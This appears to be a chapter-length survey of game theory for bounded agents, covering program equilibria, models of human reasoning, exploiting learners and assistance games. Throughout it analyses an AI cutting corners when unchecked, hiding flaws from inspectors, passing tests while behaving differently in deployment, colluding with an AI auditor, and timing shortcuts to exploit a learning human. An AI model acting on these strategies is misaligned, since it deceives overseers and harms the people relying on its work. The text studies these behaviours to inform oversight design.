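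Suppose two programs are at an equilibrium and both take at most *n*^*r* steps. Halpern and colleagues show that, for large *n*, neither is likely to solve more than 60*r* puzzles. But a program that takes about *n*^(60*r*+2) steps, which is still polynomial time, can solve 60*r* + 1 puzzles by trying every string. A player who is not ahead can switch to that program and almost certainly win. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, switching raises the player's expected payoff from at most 0 to nearly 1, so the original pair was not close to an equilibrium. The other player can then respond with an even slower program. The game is like a contest to name the largest whole number, and Halpern and colleagues compare it to the race among Bitcoin miners for faster hardware.

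This is consistent with the minimax theorem, because each game in the sequence is finite and has an equilibrium in which both players solve every puzzle. But solving them all by trying every string takes about *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. Polynomial-time players therefore cannot use the equilibrium strategies, and no polynomial-time program is the best, because a slower polynomial-time program can always beat it.

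The proof assumes more than the existence of one-way functions. It requires that no program running for at most 2^(*k*/30) steps can invert *f* on *k*-bit strings with probability above 2^(−*k*/10). The refutation of ETH does not rule out such functions, because the new 3-SAT algorithms would invert *f* this quickly only if the circuit computing *f* were barely larger than its input. The argument also applies only to enormous games. Even when *r* = 1, *n* must exceed 2^60 before the list contains 61 puzzles.

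A fixed time limit does not guarantee an equilibrium either. In another example from the same paper, two players with *T* steps each play matching pennies, then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can. The player with the longer output gets a bonus of 1. Tossing a coin takes a step, so a player who randomises can do better by making the best fixed choice and printing one more character. But matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomness.

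Time limits can also create equilibria. If the players receive a single *n*-bit puzzle, players with unlimited time must both solve it at equilibrium, but polynomial-time players are at equilibrium if both guess at random, because neither has more than a negligible chance of doing better. A property proved for the equilibria of unlimited players therefore may not hold for the equilibria of time-limited players.

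### Too little memory to defect

Limited memory can make cooperation stable. When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated for a known number of rounds, a player can cooperate until the other defects, and then defect in every remaining round. If both players have unlimited memory, this strategy is only an approximate equilibrium, because each could gain by defecting in the last round. A player with too little memory to count the rounds can't exploit this, because it can't tell which round is the last.

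A simple machine with fewer internal states than the game has rounds cannot count all the rounds. As long as the other player cooperates, the machine receives the same input every round, so once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle of states. In a 100-round game, a deterministic machine with 99 states must therefore first defect by round 99 or not at all. With the payoffs used earlier (0.6 each for cooperating, 0.2 each for defecting, and 1 for defecting against a cooperator), defecting in round 99 gains 0.4 but loses 0.4 in round 100, when both players defect. Defecting earlier is worse, so cooperating in every round is an exact equilibrium.

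Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that bounds on the size of such machines can sustain cooperation. According to *Algorithmic Rationality*, his equilibria use complicated strategies and large machines. The players act at random for a while and must then remember what happened, which takes many states.

If using memory reduces a player's payoff, there is a simpler equilibrium in which both players use tit-for-tat. Each player sees the other's last move before choosing, so tit-for-tat needs no memory, while defecting only in the last round requires a counter. Halpern and Pass use payoffs from −5 to 5 and discount later rounds. If each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, defecting in round 100 gains only about 0.00005, so even a tiny penalty for using memory outweighs the gain. If only one player faces the penalty, that player uses tit-for-tat and the other cooperates until the last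 round. An AI system that faces no penalty would then cooperate for 99 rounds with a person who does, and defect in the hundredth.

### Repeated games with three or more players

In infinitely repeated games, players can sustain an equilibrium by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. With two players, the harshest punishment can be found by solving a zero-sum game with linear programming. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in the two-player case. In 2010, Christian Borgs and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard with three or more players. They showed how to add one player to any game so that an approximate equilibrium of the enlarged game, when repeated, can be used to find an approximate equilibrium of the original.

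In a three-player game, two players have to coordinate to punish the third. Suppose an AI system hides a flaw in one of two files, and two inspectors catch it only if they both open the right file. If each inspector chooses a file by tossing a separate coin, they catch the flaw a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. If they secretly share one coin toss, they catch it half the time. They cannot agree on a file in public, because the AI would then hide the flaw in the other one.

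Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its conclusion that such equilibria are hard to find. They change the model so that players can deviate only to strategies that run in polynomial time and can remember earlier computations. If secure public-key encryption exists, an algorithm can then find an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

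In this equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of actions. If one deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They expand this number into a long sequence that looks random to any polynomial-time program, and use it to coordinate as they punish the deviator forever. The equilibrium depends on the limit on running time, because a player without that limit could break the encryption and avoid the punishment.

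Punishing a player can also hurt the punishers, which makes the threat less credible. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm with shorter punishments. This algorithm also changes the encryption keys regularly, because for any published key, some short program already contains the matching secret, even if nobody knows how to find it.

This dispute matters for groups of AI systems and people, where the answer depends on how much computing power a deviating system has. It does not affect a repeated game between one person and one AI system, because that game has only two players.

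### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike ordinary players, programs can read each other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 0.6, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 0.2. Tennenholtz proved that this method can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players can reach with independent strategies and that gives each player at least its minmax payoff.

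In check-or-trust, programs that can read each other's code can eliminate shortcuts. The human submits a program that trusts if the AI's code matches an agreed text and checks otherwise. The AI submits a program that complies if the human's code matches its agreed text and cuts corners otherwise. The human then trusts, the AI complies, and both get 0. Neither player gains by submitting a different program. If the human does so, the AI cuts corners and the human gets at most −1. If the AI does so, the human checks and the AI gets at most 0.

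Equilibria that depend on the programs having identical text are fragile. Adding a comment to one program, or rewriting it in another language, makes the two programs defect against each other.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program tries to prove what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call one such program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to *k* symbols, cooperates if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it never cooperates with a program that defects.

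Two copies of DUPOC both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95 per cent guessed that both would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem (1955). Let *P* be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. The conditional "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" is easy to prove, because DUPOC would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a standard system of arithmetic that can prove this conditional can also prove *P*. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used the theorem to show that such programs cooperate when they can search proofs of any length.

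The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a short proof, the programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a short proof. The programs could then verify that the proof exists and combine this fact with the sentence to get a slightly longer proof that they cooperate. They would find that proof and cooperate. This reasoning proves the sentence. If the reasoning is short enough, the sentence has a short proof, so the programs cooperate.

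With a limited search, every proof in this argument has to fit within the limit. Critch showed that the argument has a fixed length apart from the symbols needed to write the number *k*, which has about log₂ *k* binary digits. The search limit therefore has to grow faster than any constant multiple of log *k*, assuming that a proof about another proof is longer by at most a constant factor. DUPOC's limit is *k*, which easily meets this condition. Raising *k* from a million to a trillion only increases the number of binary digits from 20 to 40. The theorem guarantees cooperation when *k* is above some threshold, but it does not give the threshold.

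Critch's result covers any two programs, identical or not, that cooperate on finding a proof that the other cooperates, if each allows for longer proofs when the other program is longer. Critch and colleagues also cover programs that randomise. If each program cooperates with probability *q* when it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1.

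A short proof can still be hard to find. A program that tries every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. If it tries the right proof first, it finishes in a fraction of a second, but someone has to supply that proof. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DUPOCs with a better search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and left building them as an open problem.

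Small changes in a program's design can reverse the outcome. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC.

Critch and colleagues could not prove what DUPOC does against CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC is the one that defects, and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with the proof assistant Lean. They did not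 run the programs, because the proof searches would take too long.

They also identified a problem that a larger search limit may not solve. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. Against DUPOC, its search fails, so it cooperates. But DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove in at most *k* symbols that the other program's search of all proofs up to *k* symbols will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it does, the proof system can prove in about *k* symbols that no proof of about *k* symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction. Whether it can do so is an open question in logic, so we do not know whether DUPOC cooperates or defects here.

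### Cooperation by simulation

A program can run the other program instead of proving what it will do, but two programs that run each other can loop forever. Reflective oracles avoid this loop with an imaginary device, but Caspar Oesterheld found a method in 2019 that needs only random numbers. With probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated action.

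When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each level has probability ε of being the last. The expected number of levels is 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both players cooperate. A player whose program always defects gets 1 with probability 0.05 and 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.24 instead of the 0.6 from mutual cooperation.

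This method treats two programs the same if they behave the same, even if their code differs. It also works on neural networks, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about them. But with three players, each program would have to simulate the other two. With ε = 0.05, each run would start 1.9 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations could grow without limit.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem by having each program draw its depth at the start and simulate the others only at smaller depths. The simulations then form an imaginary repeated game, in which programs can respond to all earlier rounds. If the programs store results instead of repeating simulations, and each program's rule for responding to earlier rounds runs in polynomial time, the expected running time is polynomial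 in 1/ε.

The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether they share a source of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by correlating their actions, as long as each player gets more than its minmax payoff. If they do not, a program may cooperate in a simulation but defect in the actual game. In one three-player example, everyone gets 10 by cooperating, but a player can get more than 10.6 by defecting three quarters of the time, even if the others punish every defection they see in simulation. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared randomness, no simulation method of the general kind they study can sustain everything that Tennenholtz's method can.

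### Cooperation by training

Developers usually train AI systems by adjusting numerical parameters, not by choosing programs from a list. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models players who can see each other's parameters. Each player has one parameter, and its probability of cooperating rises with its own parameter plus γ times the other player's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its parameter in the direction that increases its own payoff.

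Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each extra percentage point of a player's own cooperation lowers its expected payoff by 0.003, while each extra point of the other's cooperation raises it by 0.007. When a player raises its number, both players become more likely to cooperate, and the other's probability rises γ times as much as its own. Selfish learning therefore moves toward cooperation when γ is above 3/7, which matches the general formula that Todorov and colleagues derive.

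If γ is too small, both players learn to defect. In some experiments, neural networks could see each other's parameters but also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other. They did not reliably learn to cooperate when they started with no response at all.

### Why this suits AI systems better than people

Critch writes that reading another player's source code is "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". Developers can copy an AI system, run it many times on the same input and give its weights to another system, but nobody can do this with a person. A person also can't search for proofs about a large neural network, and even a computer may be unable to find useful ones.

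Partial information about the other player's program may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the pure program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, and check-or-trust has no pure equilibrium. Testing an AI system before deployment can provide only this kind of partial information, because a system that can distinguish tests from real tasks can pass every test and still cut corners later.

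Cooperation among AI systems may be easy to achieve but bad for people. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of collusion, such as an AI auditor and the system it audits agreeing not to report each other. In a library of eight programs that could read each other fully, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating. When they gave the programs less information about each other, cooperation generally fell. A designer who relies on one AI system to check another may therefore want to limit what the two systems can learn about each other.

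A human can still benefit from playing through a program when the AI reads the human's code but the human doesn't read the AI's. Suppose the human lets a program play check-or-trust, the program checks 26 per cent of the time, and the AI knows this. Cutting corners would give the AI −0.04 on average, so it complies. The human's expected payoff is −0.26, compared with −1 at the Nash equilibrium. The human does not need to read or predict the AI's code, but the AI has to choose a best response, and the human has to leave the program in charge despite the temptation to stop checking.

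## Modelling a human who is not fully rational

The designers of an AI system can fix a model of the human in advance, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each human action in each situation. The system can then treat the human as part of its environment and only has to plan its own best response, not find an equilibrium. This removes the circularity that makes equilibria hard to find, although the planning can still be hard.

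It also avoids assuming that people play equilibrium strategies, which they often don't. In the "beauty contest" game, players pick numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that groups in experiments usually average between 20 and 35.

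### Counting steps of reasoning

*Level-k* models explain such results by limiting how far players think ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Random choices in the beauty contest average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. An AI that knows a person's level can predict their choice by working up from level 0, one best response at a time.

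In check-or-trust, a level-1 human checks, because a human who trusted an AI that cuts corners half the time would lose 2 on average. Humans at levels 2 and 3 trust, those at levels 4 and 5 check, and the pattern repeats. An AI that misjudges the human's level by one can therefore predict the wrong action.

In Camerer and colleagues' *cognitive hierarchy* model, players who do *k* steps of reasoning assume that the others are a mix of players who do fewer. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so its mean is enough to describe the population. The median estimate of this mean was 1.61 across 24 sets of beauty-contest data, and means between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games. With a mean of 1.5, about 22 per cent of people do no steps and choose at random, 33 per cent do one step, 25 per cent do two, and only 7 per cent do more than three.

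In check-or-trust, this model predicts that people who do one step of reasoning will check. Those who do two or more steps will trust, because they expect the AI to cut corners at most a fifth of the time. A randomly chosen person checks with probability 0.45, so the AI's best response is to comply. But an AI that could recognise the 44 per cent who do two or more steps would cut corners with them.

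The model is easy to solve because each player assumes that everyone else thinks less. Camerer and colleagues also considered players who know that others think as far ahead as they do. That version requires finding a fixed point at every step, and it fitted the data worse.

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested such theories on 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. They scored each theory on a scale from 0 per cent, for predicting no better than random choice, to 100 per cent, for matching a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent. Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion scored 82 per cent, and a level-2 model whose noise could vary from game to game scored 96 per cent.

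People chose more noisily in games that were harder to reason about, so a model fitted to simple interactions may fail on complicated ones. They got no feedback between games, so the data describe first encounters rather than long experience with one AI system. Every game they played had at least one pure equilibrium, but check-or-trust has none.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Most interactions last more than one move, and an AI cannot directly see what a person wants or believes. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) represents this kind of problem as an agent acting over time in a world whose state it sees only in part. In an *interactive POMDP*, the hidden state includes a model of the other agent. Level-0 beliefs are only about the physical world, level-1 beliefs are also about the other agent's level-0 model, and each higher level adds beliefs about the other agent's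 model one level down.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) limits nested beliefs to a finite level because no program can carry out the reasoning of an agent whose beliefs are nested infinitely. Even with this limit, planning is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps and undecidable over an infinite future. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and a fast algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP and PPAD quickly. Replacing an equilibrium with a best response therefore does not guarantee an easier problem. The hardness comes from planning under uncertainty and is also present in ordinary POMDPs, which have no second agent.

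Nesting also makes computation grow exponentially with both the number of levels and the number of future steps, according to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012). If an agent considers ten possible models of the other at each level, three levels give a thousand combinations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that beliefs nested two or more levels deep are hard even to write down, because they assign probabilities to other probability distributions, which can be arbitrarily complicated.

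*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses a simplification inspired by the cognitive hierarchy. It ignores hidden information inside the nested models and solves each level once, so the computation needed to model the other agent grows only in proportion to the number of levels. Since few people seem to reason more than three steps ahead, the depth of nesting may not be the main obstacle, but planning long interactions still takes a lot of computation.

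### Noisy responses

Level-k players make no mistakes given their beliefs. In a *quantal response* model, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best. In the standard version, a player with two actions chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ*d*)), where *d* is how much more the player expects to earn from the first action than from the second. The *precision* λ is 0 for a player who chooses at random. As λ grows, the player approaches an exact best response.

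In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds noisily to the other's actual probabilities. For check-or-trust, let *p* again be the probability that the human checks and *q* the probability that the AI cuts corners. The two equations are

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(4*q* − 1))) and *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1 − 4*p*))).

With λ = 1, the solution is *p* ≈ 0.51 and *q* ≈ 0.26, compared with 1/4 and 1/4 at the Nash equilibrium. The human is almost indifferent between checking and not checking, so noise leads them to check about half the time. Cutting corners now gives the AI an average payoff about 1.04 lower than complying, so it does this only by mistake, about a quarter of the time. Undetected shortcuts fall from 19 to 13 per cent of tasks. With λ = 10, the probabilities are about 0.28 and 0.23, much closer to the Nash equilibrium.

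This model is circular again, because each player's probabilities depend on the other's. With enough noise, the problem is easy. If the players take turns responding with precision λ = 1, their probabilities settle, but with λ = 10 they cycle, much as exact best responses do. A noisy player with *N* actions loses at most (ln *N*)/λ in expected payoff compared with a best response, so when λ is high, a quantal response equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium with small ε. A fast method that worked for every λ would therefore find approximate Nash equilibria quickly, which the hardness results make unlikely.

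### Adding risk aversion

How much noise is enough depends on the payoffs, since multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) remove this dependence by making players risk-averse as well. Each player guards against the other departing from its expected mixture, but gives less weight to larger departures. The parameter τ measures how strongly a player guards against these departures, and ε here measures noise instead of the distance from equilibrium.

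For two standard ways of measuring risk and noise, low-regret learning finds an equilibrium of a two-player game efficiently whenever

ε₁τ₁ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1,

whatever the payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing each ε by ten and multiplying each τ by ten, so the product stays the same.

The proof gives each player an imaginary adversary who chooses the departures. The adversary gains whatever the player loses in the game, so these payoffs cancel, as in a zero-sum game. The two real players then affect each other only through the penalties on their adversaries' departures, and enough noise outweighs this effect. Averaging each player's strategies over a run of learning then gives an equilibrium, which it does not do in general-sum games without these changes. Risk aversion without noise is not enough, and it can even stop a zero-sum game from being zero-sum.

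A designer can choose ε and τ for the AI but not for the human. If the human's two parameters multiply to 0.1, the AI's must multiply to at least 10, so the AI has to be very noisy, very cautious or both. It would then no longer maximise its original payoff, and a guarantee proved for Nash equilibria would need a new proof.

Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters that satisfy their condition and reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 per cent. This is weak evidence that people fit the model, because each game has only two probabilities to match and the model has four parameters.

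*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) showed that under somewhat stronger conditions the equilibrium is unique and shifts only gradually as the payoffs change. Small errors in measuring payoffs then cannot lead the players to different equilibria. However, uniqueness can rule out useful conventions. In the file-format game, where both players receive 1 if they choose the same format, swapping the two formats leaves the game unchanged. If each player's noise and caution are also the same for both formats, the swap must leave the only equilibrium unchanged, so each player picks each format half the time. They match only half the time, although they could always match by settling on one format.

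### An assistant trained against a model of people

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment with a fixed human model in *AssistanceZero*. They built an assistance game in Minecraft in which an AI assistant helps a person build a house. Both receive the same reward for correct changes to the blocks, but only the person can see the plan. The game has more than 10^400 possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions at each step. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

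Fixing the human model turned the problem into a POMDP for the assistant. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at first because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful adjustments, it built only about 7 per cent of each house. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the human's plan and next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures. With the same human model, its assistant built 27 per cent of each house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158.

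Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward, three imitated recordings of five people, and three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The table shows both reward-maximising models and the best predictor from each of the other two groups. Prediction error here measures how badly a model predicts people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
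|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models were too competent and predicted people badly. The pure imitation models predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, so they built too slowly. Assistants trained with the piKL models generally performed best, even when tested with the other human models, while those trained with the reward-maximising models performed worst.

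Sixteen people then built houses alone and with each of three helpers: the AssistanceZero assistant, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and an expert human. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This shows that best responses to a good human model can help real people in a large game, though the study was small and the goal was always a precise plan.

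Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same method for chatbots, with one language model playing the human and another judging whether the task was completed. No version at that scale seems to have been published yet. In later theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies efficient learning when the human and the assistant interact repeatedly.

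### When the model is wrong

When an AI best responds to a model of a human, any guarantee about its payoff depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the AI and the human interact once, payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the model's predicted probability for every set of human actions is within δ of the true probability. The AI's estimate of the expected payoff of each of its actions is then wrong by at most δ, so the action it chooses earns, in expectation, within 2δ of what a true best response would earn.

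But this bounds only the AI's own loss. Suppose that in check-or-trust, a human with precision 1 expects the AI always to comply. They check 27 per cent of the time, which is enough to make compliance the AI's best response. If the AI overestimates their precision as 1.2, it predicts that they check only 23 per cent of the time, so it always cuts corners. This mistake lowers the AI's average payoff by less than 0.08 per task, but it lowers the human's from −0.27 to −3.19 until they react.

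Errors can also change what the AI thinks the human wants. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what an assistant learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, not only on the action it sees. If a person removes a block, the assistant has to know how likely they were to remove it under each possible plan. An assistant that assumes every removal is deliberate will misread an accidental one.

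### Profiting from a person who learns

People also change their behaviour with experience, so an accurate model has to include how they learn. In a general-sum game, an AI can use such a model to increase its payoff. The AI's *Stackelberg value* is the highest payoff it can get by committing to one mixed strategy when the human best responds, with ties broken in the AI's favour. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that, under mild conditions, an AI can get about this payoff per round against any low-regret learner by playing the same strategy every round.

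In check-or-trust, suppose the AI cuts corners at random in 24 per cent of rounds, whatever the human does. The human then loses an average of 0.96 per round by trusting and 1 by checking, so a human who uses Hedge, the low-regret method that favours actions with higher past totals, eventually learns to trust almost always. The AI earns about 0.24 per round, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium, and undetected shortcuts rise from 19 to 24 per cent of rounds. Judged by their own payoffs, the human is slightly better off than at the Nash equilibrium and has no reason to object.

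The AI can also time its shortcuts. It could comply for the first 750 of 1,000 rounds and take shortcuts in the last 250. Even if the human finds out about every shortcut afterward, a human using Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds still trusts with probability above 95 per cent for nearly 200 of those 250 rounds, because trusting worked so well earlier. Always trusting and always checking would each have led to a total loss of 1,000, so low regret does not protect the human from a long run of shortcuts.

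Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that an AI cannot do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a low-regret learner with only two actions, as in check-or-trust. It sometimes can against a *mean-based* learner with three actions. Mean-based learners, such as Hedge, rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is far below another's.

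In their example, the Stackelberg value is 0. The exploiter plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. A learner who had seen only Bottom would choose Mid, which loses the exploiter 2 per round. But Mid did so badly during the first half that the learner chooses Right instead, which gives the exploiter 2 per round. Over *T* rounds, the exploiter earns about *T*. This does not work against learners with low swap regret, who would notice that playing Mid every time they played Right would have earned them more. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that such learners limit the exploiter to the Stackelberg value in the long run.

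Several learners can be harder to exploit than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two low-regret learners in which the exploiter earns less than the Stackelberg value.

Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a nearly optimal sequence of actions against the learning algorithm Hedge. On some games, the exploiter's total payoff falls short of the optimum by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to exploiters who can randomise.

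The proof turns a network into a game where the exploiter must first "activate" points and later "harvest" them for reward. Activating two connected points leads the learner to choose "alarm" actions that limit the exploiter's reward. To earn nearly the maximum, the exploiter must therefore find a large set of points with no connections between them, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

Planning against a learner is easier in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that best responding to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round earns at least the game's value, while the learner's low regret limits how much more any plan could earn. But *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) proved that, for some learning rules, finding the best plan is hard even in zero-sum games.

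These hardness results offer people little protection, because an AI can gain without a nearly optimal plan. For any two-player payoff table, linear programming quickly finds the best mixed strategy to commit to, and in check-or-trust, finding it takes one line of algebra. In an assistance game, the AI has no reason to exploit the human as long as it is trained on the reward they share. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warned that this could encourage it to stop the human from building and place the blocks itself.

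## Assistance games: how much of the best joint plan can be found

An assistant that shares a person's reward has no motive to exploit them, but the two must still find a good way to work together. Assistance games usually have many equilibria, and the guarantee covers only the best joint plan. Finding that plan is NP-hard even for a single exchange, although efficient algorithms can find a plan with at least a fixed fraction of its value.

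### The game and its guarantee

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant act over a series of steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the possible states of the world, each player's actions, the probability of each next state, a set of possible preferences, and a reward that depends on the state, both actions and the human's preference. Only the human knows the preference, but both players know how likely each preference was at the start. Both also see the state and each other's actions, and receive the same reward. A *policy* specifies what a player does after every possible history, and the human's policy also depends on the preference.

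The best joint plan is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Since the reward is the human's own, by definition no other pair serves the human better on average. Results that describe what such plans look like are more informative.

In one example, a human makes two office supplies while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.49, the most valuable pair the human can make is two staples, worth 1.02. But the assistant would then infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their pair is worth 0.02 less, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between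 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

The best joint plan in an assistance game would be easy to find from a full payoff table, because it is the cell with the highest number. But as with other games that last many steps, the table would be exponentially large.

### One planner instead of two

An assistance game is a special case of a *decentralised POMDP*, in which several agents share a reward but each sees different things. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that planning over a limited number of steps in these problems is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem, even if P = NP, and general methods for decentralised POMDPs take doubly exponential time. Planning is difficult because each agent's best action depends on everything it has seen and everything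 the others might have seen.

Assistance games are easier because the human's preference is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator picks the assistant's action and gives the human a rule that names an action for every possible preference. The human takes the action named for their own preference. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can infer from this action which preferences are now more likely.

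This turns the game into an ordinary POMDP, with one agent planning in a partly hidden world. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible preferences, which is exponentially smaller than in the general case. The reduction also means the assistant can forget the history if it tracks the current state and its belief about the preference. The human's best action can depend on that belief too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the human can compute this belief, because both players know the starting probabilities. Few people could do this in practice with more than a handful of possible preferences.

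Planning in a POMDP is still PSPACE-hard, and the coordinator has a huge number of options at each step. With 10 human actions and 20 possible preferences, the coordinator could give the human any of 10^20 rules.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to consider all these rules. Its method plans backward from the last step. Any plan for the assistant specifies how it will respond to each human action, and the human knows the preference. The planner can therefore calculate the human's best action for each preference and search only over the assistant's actions, and it still finds the best joint plan.

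In the test game, a human and a robot prepare a meal, but only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new method solved the six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds.

The new method still scales badly with the number of actions. The assistant's plan specifies an action now and, for each action the human might take, another plan for the remaining steps. With two ingredients, each player has three actions (prepare either ingredient or wait), so there are 81 possible two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans. A third ingredient raises the counts to 1,024 and about 4.4 trillion. Exact methods discard inferior plans as they go, but Malik and colleagues had to use approximate methods for larger games.

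Malik and colleagues' method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value given the assistant's plan. In simulations with four recipes, the pair prepared the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time when the human was teaching, even if the human made mistakes. When the human acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the human was rational and 40 per cent if the human made mistakes. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach, though the researchers call it very preliminary.

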